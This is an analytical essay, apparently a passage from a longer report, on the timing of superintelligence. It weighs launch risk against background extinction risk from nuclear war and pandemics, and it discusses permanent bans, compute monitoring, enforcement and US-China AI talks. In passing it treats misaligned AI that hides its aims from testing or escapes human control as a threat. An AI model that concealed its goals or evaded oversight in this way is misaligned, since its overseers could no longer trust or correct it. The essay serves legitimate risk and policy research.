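Future generations dominate the calculation in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom first shows that delay is enormously wasteful if every possible life counts equally. The stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support about 10²³ people at 10 billion per star. He therefore estimates that each second's delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. This seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible.

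But Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only a tiny share of what extinction would lose. If humanity could use galaxies at a steady rate for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of their total value. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict.

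By this standard, the commenter's 11-year wait is easily justified. It reduces the risk of extinction by about 12 percentage points, which would be worth a delay of more than 120 million years. The deaths of existing people during the wait still matter on the impersonal view, but they are far fewer than the future lives that extinction would prevent. A stronger reason not to wait is that something else could destroy humanity in the meantime.

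*Astronomical Waste* also contains the beginnings of the 2026 argument. Bostrom wrote that people who take the person-affecting view should emphasize speed more, because existing people have to live long enough to benefit from new technology. They would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be rational for humanity. The 2026 paper quantifies a conflict that Bostrom had already described, and doesn't retract the earlier paper.

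### How much weight future generations need

People can give future generations some weight without letting them outweigh everyone alive. Suppose losing all future generations would be *W* times as bad as losing the long lives that a successful launch would give everyone alive today. Setting *W* = 0 gives Bostrom's timing model. The table uses his death rates and an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. It shows how much people lose by launching immediately or waiting ten years too long, compared with the best delay. Losses are in years of life expectancy per existing person, or the equivalent.

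| Weight on future generations (*W*) | Best delay | Loss from launching immediately | Loss from waiting ten years too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | Less than 1 year | 109 years |
| 1 | 7 years | 95 years | 84 years |
| 10 | 28 years | 2,242 years | 46 years |

If future generations are given no weight, waiting too long is by far the worse mistake, which reverses the asymmetry. If they matter as much as existing people, waiting too long and launching immediately are about equally bad. If they matter ten times as much, launching immediately is almost 50 times worse. *Astronomical Waste* uses weights vastly higher than ten.

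The reversal in the first row also depends on Bostrom's assumptions. With the more realistic death rates, existing people would lose about 84 years of life expectancy from launching immediately and about 56 from waiting ten years too long, even if future generations counted for nothing. With his own death rates but an initial risk of 50%, they would lose about 210 and 88 years. Undercaution is worse in both cases, but only by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, and defenders of the asymmetry usually have a far larger difference in mind. With his death rates and an initial risk of only 5%, any delay would be a mistake, and existing people would lose 250 years of life expectancy from a ten-year delay.

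Deaths from delayed cures therefore count against the asymmetry mainly for people who give little or no weight to future generations, and most of all when the risk from AI is already low. Those people can't blame a less careful developer for these deaths, because the deaths would happen without one. People who give great weight to future generations can accept that a needless delay would kill hundreds of millions and still think extinction would be far worse.

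## Nuclear war, pandemics and other risks that continue during a delay

Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival can also object to a long delay, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity in the meantime. Such disasters are counterexamples to the reduction claim if no AI helped cause them, but whether they also threaten the asymmetry depends on how likely they are.

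### Accumulating and one-off risks

A family living below a cracked dam is in some danger every year it stays. To move away, it has to cross a flooded river, a danger it faces only once. Waiting for the water to fall makes the crossing safer but keeps the family below the dam for longer.

Background risk accumulates over time. At 0.1% a year, it comes to about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a century. Transition risk comes from the launch of superintelligence, not from the years before it. In a 2014 book, Bostrom called the first kind state risks and the second kind step risks.

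The argument against waiting is that safe superintelligence would greatly reduce the yearly risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, suggests that it could invent protective technologies or help people settle in space, so that civilisation would survive the Earth's destruction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a similar view as an objection to its own advice. The objection is that if aligned superintelligence can solve humanity's other problems, people need to prepare only for alignment for now.

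### When to stop waiting

Binder's 2021 model gives a rule for when to launch a superintelligence. It assumes that an aligned one would end all further danger, that a misaligned one would kill everyone, and that people want only to maximise the chance of the good outcome.

Let *b* be the background risk per year and *p* the risk from launching, which falls at a rate *r* as safety research continues. Someone who launches after *t* years succeeds with probability

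e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*)

The first factor is the chance that humanity lasts until the launch, and the second is the chance that it survives the launch. Another year of waiting lowers the first factor by a proportion *b*. It also lowers *p* by *rp*, which raises the second factor by a proportion *rp*/(1 − *p*). The two effects cancel when *rp* = *b*(1 − *p*), or

*p* = *b*/(*b* + *r*)

People should wait until the launch risk falls to this level, then launch. If the risk starts at *p*₀, the best wait is (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*b* + *r*)/*b*] years. Bostrom's formula for existing people is nearly the same, with their yearly death rate in place of *b*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* credits both Bostrom and Binder with the underlying condition.

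Suppose the launch risk is 20% today and *r* is 0.1, so the risk falls by about 9.5% a year. Launching today carries a total risk of 20% whatever the background risk *b* is, but the total for longer waits depends heavily on *b*.

| Yearly background risk (*b*) | Best wait | Total risk with the best wait | Total risk after waiting a century | Wait that is as risky as launching today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
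| 0.003% | 65 years | 0.2% | 0.3% | About 7,400 years |
| 0.1% | 30 years | 3.9% | 9.5% | 223 years |
| 0.5% | 14 years | 11.4% | 39% | 44 years |
| 1% | 8 years | 16% | 63% | 19 years |

At Carlsmith's figure of 0.1%, even waiting a century is less than half as dangerous as launching today. Launching today adds 16 percentage points of risk compared with the best plan, while waiting 70 years too long adds fewer than six. At 0.5%, waiting a century is the more dangerous choice, adding 28 points compared with about nine for launching today.

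The result also depends on the initial launch risk. If that risk is only 2% and *b* is 0.1%, the best wait is seven years, and any wait longer than about 16 years is worse than launching immediately. A century's wait would carry a risk of 9.5%. A long pause is most likely to be overcautious when the launch risk is already low, so a low value of *b* is not enough to defend the asymmetry.

Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The gamble can be rational because superintelligence would protect people from other dangers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead weighs the risk of immediate extinction against faster economic growth. In one example, growth accelerates to 30%, but a fairly risk-averse planner would accept at most about a 0.0028% risk of extinction.

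A government that fears nuclear attack may face a much higher yearly risk than humanity as a whole. If it put its own risk at 1% a year, then under the rule it would launch its AI once the launch risk fell to 9.1%. Humanity, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, would do better to wait until the launch risk fell to 1%. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire, because it might make the launch safe enough for the government to go ahead but still too dangerous for everyone else. A high background risk is dangerous in itself and can also make a rival less careful.

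### Other dangerous technologies

McAleese asks whether a one-year delay would reduce the risk from AI by more than it increased other risks. In 2022 he guessed that a superintelligence built immediately would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. For the other risks he used estimates from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. The combined risk from natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage was about 0.003% a year, roughly 300 times smaller than the reduction in AI risk from a year of research. McAleese thinks that if these were the only other dangers, superintelligence could be delayed for a thousand years.

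McAleese assumes steady progress, which favours waiting. In Binder's example, each year of research removes less risk than the year before, so waiting eventually does more harm than good. If research instead removes one percentage point every year, waiting is worthwhile for the full 50 years as long as *b* is below 1%. McAleese accepts that returns may diminish and calls his figures very uncertain.

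McAleese no longer recommends such a long delay once he includes other new technologies. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made risks, and 1 in 50 from other human-made risks. Together these come to about 8%, nearly as much as his 10% for AI. McAleese treats them as step risks, since much of the danger comes when a technology arrives. If superintelligence arrived first and was aligned, it could help humanity through the risks from later technologies, whereas if it arrived last, humanity would have to get through the other risks without its help and then face AI as well.

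A step risk with a known date could act as a deadline. Suppose a new biotechnology will arrive in 15 years with a one-off 5% chance of destroying humanity, and ignore all other background risk. In the example above, the launch risk falls from 20% to 4.5% by then, so launching just before the biotechnology arrives is slightly better than waiting. If the biotechnology carried a risk of only 3%, it would be better to keep waiting after it arrived, since the launch risk could then fall almost to zero.

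Nobody knows these dates, so in practice people often spread the risk over the whole period. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.09% a year, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between McAleese's 0.003% and Carlsmith's 0.1%. (Carlsmith takes Ord's total for risks other than AI to be about 6% and rounds it up to 10%.)

Building superintelligence before the other dangerous technologies arrive would leave less time for alignment, which could cancel out the benefit. McAleese prefers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy called differential technological development. If it worked, humanity could delay superintelligence without facing the other dangerous technologies first, but he admits that countries might struggle to coordinate.

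### Estimates of the background risk

Natural risk is the best-understood part of *b*. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use how long humans have survived to estimate its upper limit. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, the chance of our species lasting 200,000 years would be less than one in a million. They therefore conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower than that, and likely below 1 in 87,000. Using the two-million-year record of the whole genus *Homo*, they get a likely limit of 1 in 870,000, or about 0.0001% a year.

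One objection is that only a species that has survived long enough can develop science and study its own past, so the record may just reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models. If science could arise early by chance, the lucky survivors of a high extinction rate would usually have a short history. In the simplest model of this kind, the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias is severe only if science takes an almost fixed time, close to 200,000 years, to develop, which they find implausible.

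*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports another objection, by the researcher Seth Baum, that natural disasters may interact with weaknesses new to modern civilisation. Even so, the most cautious limit is about one-fourteenth of Carlsmith's 0.1%, so natural risk has little effect on how long to wait. The survival record can't be used to estimate the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, which our ancestors never faced.

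Experts disagree much more about these human-made risks. Smoke from a nuclear war could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. One team estimates that the famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, while another team expects much less smoke. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken humanity's ability to respond to other threats.

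Engineered pandemics are even harder to assess. Ord estimates the risk at 1 in 30, while a 2017 assessment called extinction from an engineered biological agent extremely unlikely, though not impossible. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Ord's figure as too high. But in 2024 a group of leading scientists warned about "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They might evade predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

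Almost four years after publishing his book, Ord gave a talk on how the risks had changed. He thought climate risk had fallen, because the worst emissions and the most extreme warming now looked less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States due to expire. He saw mixed changes in pandemic risk, since scientists had developed Covid vaccines unexpectedly fast but governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. He gave no new figures and said that none of his old ones had changed much. One critic replied that the chance of extinction from nuclear war was about 6 in a trillion a year, almost a million times lower than Ord's estimate. Another objected that giving even slight weight to more pessimistic models would produce a much higher number.

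### What forecasters expected

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

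Both totals include AI. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.38%. Their figures for the other named causes add up to about 0.09%, most of it from nuclear war. They considered extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen, whereas Ord considers an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic about 33 times as likely as one from nuclear war. Williams reports that seven specialists in biological risk put the chance of extinction from all pathogens at about 1%, compared with 0.012% among superforecasters. Many participants doubted that governments would want a weapon they couldn't aim, while others expected technology to make such weapons available to many more people.

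The table shows these and other estimates as yearly rates. The rates are rough because subtracting one group's median for AI from another median doesn't give a true median for everything else. The last two columns are again based on a launch risk of 20% that falls at a rate of 0.1.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly risk from causes other than AI | Best wait | Total risk after waiting a century |
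|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, named causes only | 0.001% | 74 years | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters, total minus AI | 0.008% | 55 years | 0.8% |
| Experts, total minus AI | 0.04% | 39 years | 3.9% |
| Ord, sum of causes | 0.09% | 31 years | 9% |
| Survey of risk experts in 2008, total minus AI | 0.16% | 25 years | 15% |

Under all these estimates, waiting a century is safer than launching today at a 20% risk. None of them is close to the 0.5% that reverses the asymmetry in that example.

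The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, while Ord also counts disasters that leave survivors with no hope of recovery, but this difference can't account for the result. Superforecasters gave a 9% chance that some disaster would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, including about 2% for AI. Even if every non-AI disaster of that size permanently ruined humanity's prospects, *b* would be only about 0.09% a year.

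The tournament's forecasts could be wrong for several reasons. Nobody has shown that superforecasters can predict events decades away. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The researchers also found that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they used odds instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, but the institute hadn't tested them. The forecasts also date from October 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. A *b* of 0.5% is therefore possible, but anyone who relies on it has to explain why the world is, or will become, far more dangerous than these groups believed.

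### How much of the risk depends on AI

AI could be part of that explanation. The reduction claim covers only attacks that would have failed without a carelessly released model, so the estimates of pandemic risk need to be split between those attacks and all other causes.

*The Precipice* didn't divide the risk this way, and the best recent figures concern much smaller disasters. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, and 1.5% if LLMs gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy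 of safeguards*.

On these figures, AI help would account for four fifths of the risk. The proportion might be quite different for extinction, which would require a far deadlier pathogen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their forecasts for 2028 after seeing evidence from the 2025 laboratory trial in which LLMs gave novices little measurable help. They also predicted that if a future trial found LLMs made novices five times as successful, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double.

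Suppose that AI-assisted attacks make up either 30% or 80% of all background risk, and that careless releases of AI models make every one of these attacks possible. The last column gives the risk that would remain without those releases.

| Yearly background risk | AI-assisted share | Total risk after waiting a century | Risk without the careless releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
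| 0.1% | 80% | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 30% | 39% | 30% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 39% | 9.5% |

In the last row, waiting a century is worse than launching today at a 20% risk only because of other people's careless AI releases. In the row above, waiting would be worse even without those releases. If the yearly background risk is 0.5%, removing the AI-assisted share of that risk makes waiting a century safer than launching today only if the share exceeds about 55%.

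The table gives shares of all background risk, not just pandemic risk. Engineered pandemics make up a little over a third of Ord's total for causes other than AI, so if four fifths of that pandemic risk depended on AI, about 30% of the total would. The share could be higher if AI is involved in other disasters. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins mention that AI could contribute to military escalation and speed up dangerous research in other sciences, so some of Ord's "unforeseen" risks may also depend on it.

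The values of *b* high enough to threaten the asymmetry are therefore the most likely to involve AI. If *b* rises from 0.1% to 0.5% because models spread the ability to make weapons, four fifths of the new total is AI-assisted, as in the last row. An increase caused by a nuclear arms race, however, might not involve AI at all.

A government deciding how long to wait can't subtract the AI-assisted part of the risk just because someone else would be to blame for it. If it restrains only its own developers and careless releases continue abroad, *b* stays at 0.5% and the best wait is still 14 years. If an international agreement stops those releases and *b* falls to 0.1%, the best wait becomes 30 years.

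### Making the wait safer

Governments can lower *b* in other ways while they wait. Carlsmith notes that AI short of superintelligence could help, and that this would strengthen the case for a slowdown. Some protection needs no advanced AI. Ord recommends better air filtration, germ-killing ultraviolet light, and genetic sequencing that can detect an unfamiliar virus in wastewater before anyone has symptoms. These measures work against many natural and engineered pathogens.

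The danger could also grow during a pause, especially if biological defences don't keep up with AI. This is Carlsmith's main reason for doubting that a long slowdown would be wise, even in a well-coordinated world, though he expects the first few years of alignment research to be worth the delay. He also finds it odd to imagine a world wise enough to coordinate on AI but unable to reduce its other risks.

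The stopping rule depends on the risk in the year ahead, so an expected later rise in *b* isn't in itself a reason to launch now. Suppose *b* will stay at 0.1% for 20 years and then jump to 1%. In the example with an initial launch risk of 20%, the best plan is to wait until just before the jump. By then the launch risk will have fallen to 2.7%, and the plan's total risk is 4.6%.

### Dangers after the launch

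Binder assumes that aligned superintelligence ends all danger, which makes waiting look worse than it may be. Carlsmith thinks superintelligence could eventually make civilisation much more secure, but he would not be surprised if the years after its arrival still involved significant dangers of other kinds.

How much this matters depends on when those dangers end. If ten dangerous years followed the launch whenever it happened, they would lower the chance of success by the same proportion for every launch date, and the best wait wouldn't change. But suppose superintelligence only halved the background risk, from 0.5% to 0.25% a year, until some fixed date when humanity would become secure anyway. Each year of delay would then add only 0.25 percentage points of avoidable risk, and the best wait would grow from 14 years to 21. Waiting would be more valuable still if people could use the pause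 to prepare for the dangers after the launch.

Deployed AI may itself pose a risk that accumulates over time, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes. If so, waiting would be dangerous even in a world with no nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, because a pause in development doesn't remove models already in use. The reduction claim would cover a catastrophe caused by such a model only if a less careful developer had built it.

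## Permanent bans and the power needed to enforce them

A rule for when to stop waiting is useful only if somebody can act on it. A worldwide ban could lead to catastrophe even if no developer were careless. It might stay in force long after advanced AI had become safe enough to build, so that humanity never got the technology's benefits. The surveillance and force needed to maintain the ban could also become catastrophic.

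### Why stagnation might count as an existential catastrophe

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom listed four kinds of existential catastrophe. One is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops the technology to flourish on a far larger scale. This can seem almost as bad as extinction because, on the figures in *Astronomical Waste*, a humanity that never left Earth would have only about one ten-trillionth of its possible population.

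This reasoning assumes the value of the future grows in proportion to the number of lives in it. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study catastrophic risk, criticised the field's dominant approach as "techno-utopian" and objected that it builds contested moral views into its definitions. Someone who thinks millions of years of decent life on Earth would be a good future can regret a permanent ban without considering it nearly as bad as extinction.

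Others doubt that a ban on superintelligence would cause stagnation. Carlsmith discusses Anthony Aguirre's proposal to build "tool AI" instead of AI that is at once general, autonomous and highly capable. Aguirre hopes such tools could provide much of what people want from superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks humanity would sacrifice more than Aguirre expects, and that deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He also doubts that humanity could carry out such a decision, because restraint in practice would let too much development through.

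Human researchers might also develop the same technology without superintelligence, perhaps in a thousand years instead of ten. On the impersonal view, a delay of that length does little harm unless something else destroys humanity first. Suppose governments have a fixed chance each year of lifting a needless ban, and the risk of such a disaster is 0.1% a year. If the yearly chance of lifting the ban is 5%, the disaster comes first about 2% of the time. This rises to about 9% if the chance of lifting the ban is 1%, and to 50% if it is 0.1%. A ban that is very hard to lift can therefore deprive humanity of its future even if it isn't permanent.

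### Moratoriums that ended and moratoriums that lasted

Some past moratoriums, such as the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments, ended within a few years. Others turned into laws with no end date, such as many countries' bans on human cloning and on editing the genes of embryos that will be born. A temporary halt can also become permanent. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months, and it never restarted them. A government can also stall a technology's growth without banning it. Building a nuclear plant is legal in the United States, but strict regulation is one reason the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990.

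These examples make an indefinite ban on AI plausible. A wider set of cases is less tidy.

| Activity | Restriction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed in 1961. A 1963 treaty banned all tests except underground ones |
| Supersonic passenger flight over US land | Regulators banned it in 1973 | The president ordered them to lift the ban in 2025 |
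| Commercial whaling | Governments voted for a halt in 1982, with a review due by 1990 | The halt is still in force, but Norway hunts whales and Japan left in 2019 to resume |
| Genetically modified crops | The European Union stopped approving new ones in 1998 | Approvals resumed in 2004 |
| German nuclear power | The government shut the oldest reactors in 2011 | The last reactors closed in 2023 |
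| Research that makes viruses more dangerous | The US government paused funding for some of it in 2014 | Funding resumed in 2017. The president ordered a new pause in 2025 |

The limits on nuclear testing don't fit neatly into either group, because the first halt collapsed and the later treaty left the powers a way to keep testing. The whaling halt has lasted decades past its review date, but the countries that most wanted to hunt whales are hunting them. Germany gave up nuclear power while France kept it. A rich country can keep a ban long after its original purpose has weakened, but none of these bans deprived the whole world of something that major powers badly wanted.

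Arms control is a closer comparison in that respect. Rivals' agreements to limit valuable weapons have tended to last for decades at most. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and ended in 1936, after Japan gave notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date, but the United States left it after 30 years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes how Russia suspended its part in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, before the treaty expired. If AI turns out to be as valuable to governments as its developers expect, a ban on it seems more likely to end as these treaties did than to last like the bans on cloning.

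### Postponement without end

A ban could also continue because nobody ever feels ready to end it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but hesitates at the edge. People often give an immediate cost far more weight than their usual patience would suggest. An ordinary discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain the swimmer's hesitation. Officials who control the launch of superintelligence might likewise postpone it each time the date arrived.

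Bostrom adds that the delay could be endless even if every official were consistent. The people in charge might always be healthy and not very old, so they might personally gain from waiting several decades, and their successors would then have the same reason to wait. However, this reason fades as AI gets safer, so changes of leadership might lengthen the wait but would not make it endless. In Bostrom's own timing model, with risk falling by 10% a year, someone with 60 years left to live prefers to launch once the risk is down to about 13%. The swimmer's problem is more serious, since every launch involves some immediate risk, however small.

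Strict standards for lifting a ban could make it permanent, just as hesitation could. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. It cites a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, that calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. If the main fear is an AI that hides its aims, good test results may never produce that consensus. A long pause may also create an overhang, which would make lifting the ban more dangerous and give governments another reason to extend it.

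Some people would also have an interest in extending the ban. Finke points out that if a treaty allowed AI development to resume only after a period without serious AI incidents, anyone who wanted the ban to continue could cause an incident.

### Which kinds of pause can become permanent

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause, which differ greatly in their risk of becoming permanent. In the first, a leading developer pauses and uses up its lead. This requires no new authority, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to stop as well.

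In the second, a national government imposes a moratorium, which can last longer. Bostrom thinks officials who adopt it as a practical measure will find it easier to end than a government brought to power by a movement hostile to AI, because such a movement may make the idea of superintelligence shameful. A moratorium that exempts national security could also move AI work from companies into the military, with less public oversight and more opportunity for a coup.

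The third kind is an international prohibition. If it covers everyone, it may avoid the military exemption, but development could then continue nowhere, so this kind of ban is the most likely to become permanent. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases, and worries mainly about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion over timing. He is more hopeful about a limited version. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to appear, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle.

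### Watching chips and watching people

A ban that nobody can escape requires a way to find violations. Carlsmith thinks governments could monitor compute fairly openly. A few companies, such as the equipment maker ASML and the chip manufacturer TSMC, control essential steps in making the best chips, and large data centres use so much power that they are hard to hide.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies heavily on this. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

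But better algorithms would steadily weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to a single chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection. At Epoch AI's best guess of a factor of ten, this would happen in little more than a year. The draft treaty therefore bans research towards superintelligence as well as large training runs, though its drafters say restricting research is normally a bad idea.

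Research is much harder to police, especially in a rival's country. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty against them. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody was secretly improving algorithms would require an "extremely scary" surveillance system. He expects that limiting compute alone, and tightening the limits as algorithms improve, would make a pause of a few years feasible, but he doubts that this could support a pause lasting decades.

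Scher and colleagues are more optimistic because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations, which would be intrusive but would not amount to mass surveillance.

The number of people to watch would grow. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a different approach to machine intelligence. Watching several thousand specialists might be enough at first, but if the ban lasted until building the prohibited AI no longer took thousands of chips, governments might have to watch a large part of the population.

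### How enforcement could lead to tyranny

People who build a system to watch researchers can also use it on political opponents. Domestic regulation carries less of this risk. Carlsmith notes that an aviation authority can certify aircraft without building any, so the power to approve a technology need not include control over it. No neutral body exists to give that approval between countries. Governments might instead merge their AI projects into one, or let a single country enforce the rules through overwhelming military power. Either would concentrate power far more than ordinary regulation does.

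Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. They argue that without a halt, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and one to ten people might control it. This reply is strongest when a ban is overcautious because AI is easy to align, since the AI would then probably obey those few people.

A tyranny would also have to be worldwide and permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. A regime that obeyed its own AI ban would lack the most effective means of staying in power, since it would still depend on human soldiers and officials. It might exempt itself, but the catastrophe would then come from misuse of AI by the authority that was supposed to keep everyone safe.

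### How enforcement could lead to war

Most violations of a treaty would lead to diplomatic pressure or sanctions. The draft by Scher and colleagues also allows members to disrupt a project if those measures fail. Carlsmith thinks any agreement may need the threat of cyberattacks or bombing to back it up, and mentions that countries could deliberately build approved data centres in places their rivals could strike. This might make cheating less attractive, but it would also keep both sides prepared to attack.

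Countries have used force to stop weapons programmes before. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 without starting a wider war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, whereas the countries most able to break an AI ban, the United States and China, both have them. Bostrom warns that accusations of cheating could cause a conflict, and the accusations would not have to be true.

A war over a false accusation is a clear counterexample to the reduction claim, because there was never a forbidden AI project. If the project was real, removing the less careful actor's AI would have prevented the war, so the case passes the removal test. But the AI itself might have done nothing. Missiles would have caused the destruction, and the attackers would have launched them to enforce an overcautious ban.

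### Conditions for ending a ban

Treaty designers have tried to keep bans from becoming permanent and enforcement powers from being abused. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, which end an agreement unless its members renew it, along with transparency rules and oversight divided among several independent bodies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known advocates of a ban, want a treaty of unlimited duration, but even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

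The draft by Scher and colleagues also has no fixed end, though a country could withdraw with 12 months' notice. Their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a years-long record of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored AI project. Finke observes that such a project might become more powerful than any one member state, so governments might be reluctant to create it, and the ban would then continue by default.

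Finke proposes a shorter agreement lasting five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which AI development could safely continue. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI that escapes human control. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Members could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the shortest time yet taken to build a large AI data centre, so that members could react if an outsider began to catch up. Without such an outsider, he would not recommend a withdrawal clause. Omitting the clause would make the agreement harder to break, but would also remove a way out of a ban that had lasted too long.

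None of the treaties Finke surveyed stated what would have to be achieved for the whole agreement to end, so they offer no ready model for ending an AI ban. Most only set rules for countries that wanted to leave early. A fixed expiry date is simple and easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers who expect the ban to lapse can prepare to race as soon as it does. An expiry date therefore makes a permanent ban less likely, but it also makes restarting AI development more dangerous.

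Divided oversight protects members from an overbearing inspector, but it also helps a member that cheats. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspecting a suspected site would require a consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Either country could apparently veto an inspection on its own territory, although each would still have its own intelligence services.

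### Talks between the United States and China in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China was close to an agreement of this kind in autumn 2026. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic repeated their calls for the two countries to slow AI development together. ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports President Trump's reply that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. On the same day, China's foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering". Some people in China saw the proposed slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

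The two presidents did agree later that month to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. In November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported the US Treasury secretary as saying that the dialogue had begun. An incident channel could help prevent a war over a false accusation, but it doesn't restrain anyone's AI development. Before the summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan's *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) argued that the countries had plenty to discuss even though they weren't ready to slow down.

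### Permanence and overtaking

With so little agreement, any pause in the near future would probably leave serious rivals still developing AI. They might overtake the developers that paused, but they would also keep the pause from becoming permanent. A ban can last only if nobody is able to defect from it, and if nobody can defect, nobody less careful can build dangerous AI.

Suppose governments never lift a ban on building advanced AI, but there is a fixed chance each year that somebody builds it anyway.

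| Yearly chance that somebody defeats the ban | Chance of this within 20 years | Chance that the ban survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 18% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 37% |

Overtaking is most likely in the first row, and permanent stagnation in the last. A critic of restraint can't count both dangers in full, because the conditions that make one likely make the other unlikely. The reduction claim fits leaky bans best and fails most clearly for tight ones.

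Humanity could still face both dangers in turn, because the yearly chance of defection would not stay fixed. If a ban held until home computers could run dangerous models, as in one of Bostrom's cases, people might live through decades of background risk and then someone might defect anyway.

The risk of war, unlike a ban's permanence, is probably greatest when support is partial and a strong coalition faces one or two powerful states that refuse to stop. If every country accepts the ban, there is nobody to attack, and if hardly any do, nobody is trying to enforce it. The states that refuse might also overtake the coalition, so the risks of war and of being overtaken could peak together.

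## Whether tracing the harm to another's AI preserves the asymmetry

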